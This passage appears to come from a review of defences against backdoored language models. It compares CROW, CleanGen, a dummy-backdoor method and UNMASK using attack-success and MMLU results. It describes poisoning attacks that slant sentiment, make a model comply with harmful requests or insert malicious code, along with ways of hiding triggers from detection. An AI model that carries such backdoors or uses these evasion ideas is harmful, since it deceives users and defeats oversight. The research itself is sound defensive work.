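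The main experiments used five attacks on Llama-2-7B, an older chat model, with 5% to 100% of the fine-tuning data poisoned. Two attacks used particular words as triggers. CBA requires several words together, and EmbedX adjusts the vectors that represent the trigger words. In the other three, the trigger was the subject of the prompt. Virtual prompt injection (VPI) trains the model on slanted answers written by GPT-4. The remaining two use slanted answers written by Llama itself, one in ordinary fine-tuning and the other in preference training, where the model learns to favour the slanted answer over a normal one.

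GPT-5-nano scored the answers from 0 (no negativity) to 1 (extreme negativity). The clean model's answers scored 0.13. The next table gives averages over the three subjects and all poison rates for attacks meant to make the answers negative. The last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The clean model scored 0.46 on it.

| Attack | Negativity, no defence | Negativity after CROW | Negativity after CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
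|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| VPI | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

CROW removed most of the slant in some cases but had no useful effect on VPI, the strongest attack. In one version of VPI, each poisoned answer combined an ordinary response with a slanted one. When all the fine-tuning data was poisoned this way, the model's negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67 after CROW.

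CROW also reduced the model's general ability. Against the fine-tuning attack, it lowered the MMLU score from 0.43 to 0.32. Guessing would score 0.25 because the questions have four options, so CROW removed about three-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Das and colleagues suggest that backdoor training had changed weights that also mattered for general ability, so undoing the changes weakened both the backdoor and general ability.

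CleanGen brought every average negativity score back to within 0.01 of the clean model's, and MMLU scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.47. But its reference model was the Llama model before the attacker altered it, which a defender could have used instead of the suspect model. A less closely matched reference would also differ from the suspect model in harmless ways, such as style or knowledge, and the defence might then replace harmless words or miss slanted ones.

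The result still shows that token probabilities can reveal a slant when the comparison is good enough. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's test for spinning succeeded for a similar reason. It compared summaries of the same article with and without a name.

The evidence covers only negative slants. The model's answers were already fairly positive, and the attacks meant to make them more positive barely worked, with a best score of 0.10 compared with the clean model's 0.13. That left almost nothing for the defences to remove. Das and colleagues measured tone and general knowledge, but not whether the slanted answers were accurate or complete, so their experiments don't show how well the model still performed its primary task on triggered prompts.

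### Planting a second backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes repairing a model by planting a second backdoor and then removing it. This could work because two backdoors with the same goal may rely on the same internal changes, even if their triggers differ.

The researchers measured how each trigger changed a model's activations on average, then compared the directions of those changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For some pairs of different types, such as an inserted word and a style, it was still 0.6 to 0.8.

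To repair a model that may have a backdoor making it comply with harmful requests, the defender first fine-tunes it to comply with such requests whenever a dummy trigger, the word "BadMagic", appears. The defender then fine-tunes it again to refuse when that word appears. In the main experiments, each stage used 200 examples with the dummy trigger. The attacker's unknown trigger never appears in the defender's data.

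The next table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger. "Refusal training" means fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy backdoor.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
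| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The dummy backdoor worked best in every row, and the model's average helpfulness score rose slightly. BEEAR's best result was misleading because the repaired model's helpfulness had fallen from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy backdoor also worked on Qwen and Mistral models, though Mistral lost about half a point of helpfulness when the defender repaired a finished model. When the researchers put three unknown backdoors into one model, removing a single dummy backdoor cut the success rate of each to about 4% or less.

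CROW's results contradict those of Zeng and colleagues, who found that dirty-label attacks succeeded only 12% to 17% of the time after CROW was applied to the same Llama model, also with harmful requests. The two studies used different poisoned data, and repairs of this kind can be sensitive to training settings, but neither study establishes the cause of the discrepancy. A published success rate may therefore not hold even for another attack on the same model.

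The dummy method's main limitation is that the defender has to know the attacker's goal. In one experiment, the dummy backdoor made the model begin its replies with an insult, while the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy barely affected the unknown backdoor. The researchers suggest planting several dummies with different goals, but this would take more computation and might harm the model. They didn't test an attacker who knew about the defence and trained a backdoor to change the activations in a different direction.

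### Masking words in diffusion language models

The strongest recent results are for language models that generate text by diffusion. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* presents UNMASK, a defence that uses these models' ability to fill in masked words. Like NaviT2I for images, UNMASK masks each token of the prompt in turn and measures the effect on the first step of generation.

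It combines two scores for each token. The influence score measures how much masking the token changes the model's predictions for the answer, averaged over the five positions that change most. Influence alone isn't enough, because an ordinary word such as the subject of a question can also change the whole answer. The independence score measures how poorly the token fits the rest of the prompt:

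independence = *m* / (*m* + *c*).

Here *c* is the probability that the model assigns to the token given the rest of the prompt, and *m* is the probability when the whole prompt is masked. Suppose a recipe request contains the computing command "sudo". If *m* is 0.0004 and *c* is 0.0001, the token's independence is 0.8. For "oven", *m* might be 0.0001 and *c* 0.05, which gives an independence of 0.002. UNMASK multiplies the two scores for each token and flags the prompt if any product is above a cut-off, which the defender sets using only clean prompts.

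The researchers tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models made with two kinds of attack. The hidden goals included inserting malicious code and promoting particular content. At a false positive rate of 5%, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven defences adapted from other models. STRIP detected no more than 7%, about what random flagging would achieve. ConfGuard did equally badly against one of the attacks and never exceeded 50% against the other. However, ConfGuard was designed for models that write from left to right, so these results are weak evidence of how well it works on those models.

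Both scores were necessary. For one backdoor, the influence score alone was no better than guessing, and in another group of tests the independence score alone detected only 66% of triggered prompts. The check ran before the model wrote anything and took less than a second per prompt.

UNMASK also identifies the likely trigger, which the defender can use to repair the model. The defender freezes one copy of the model as a teacher and trains another copy to make the same predictions with the trigger present as the teacher makes without it. With 512 unlabelled clean prompts, this cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, while the quality of ordinary answers barely changed (from 3.57 to 3.56 on a scale of 1 to 5).

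The researchers also tried to evade UNMASK. It still detected every triggered prompt when the trigger was an ordinary word such as "please" at the start of the prompt. When they tried to hide a backdoor by training it to have less influence on the first step, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%.

Triggers that belong naturally in the prompt are likely to be harder to detect, because the independence score is designed to find inserted words. If a user asks for a summary of an article about a company, the rest of the article makes the company's name easy to predict. A backdoor triggered by that name could strongly influence the summary even though the name gets a low score.
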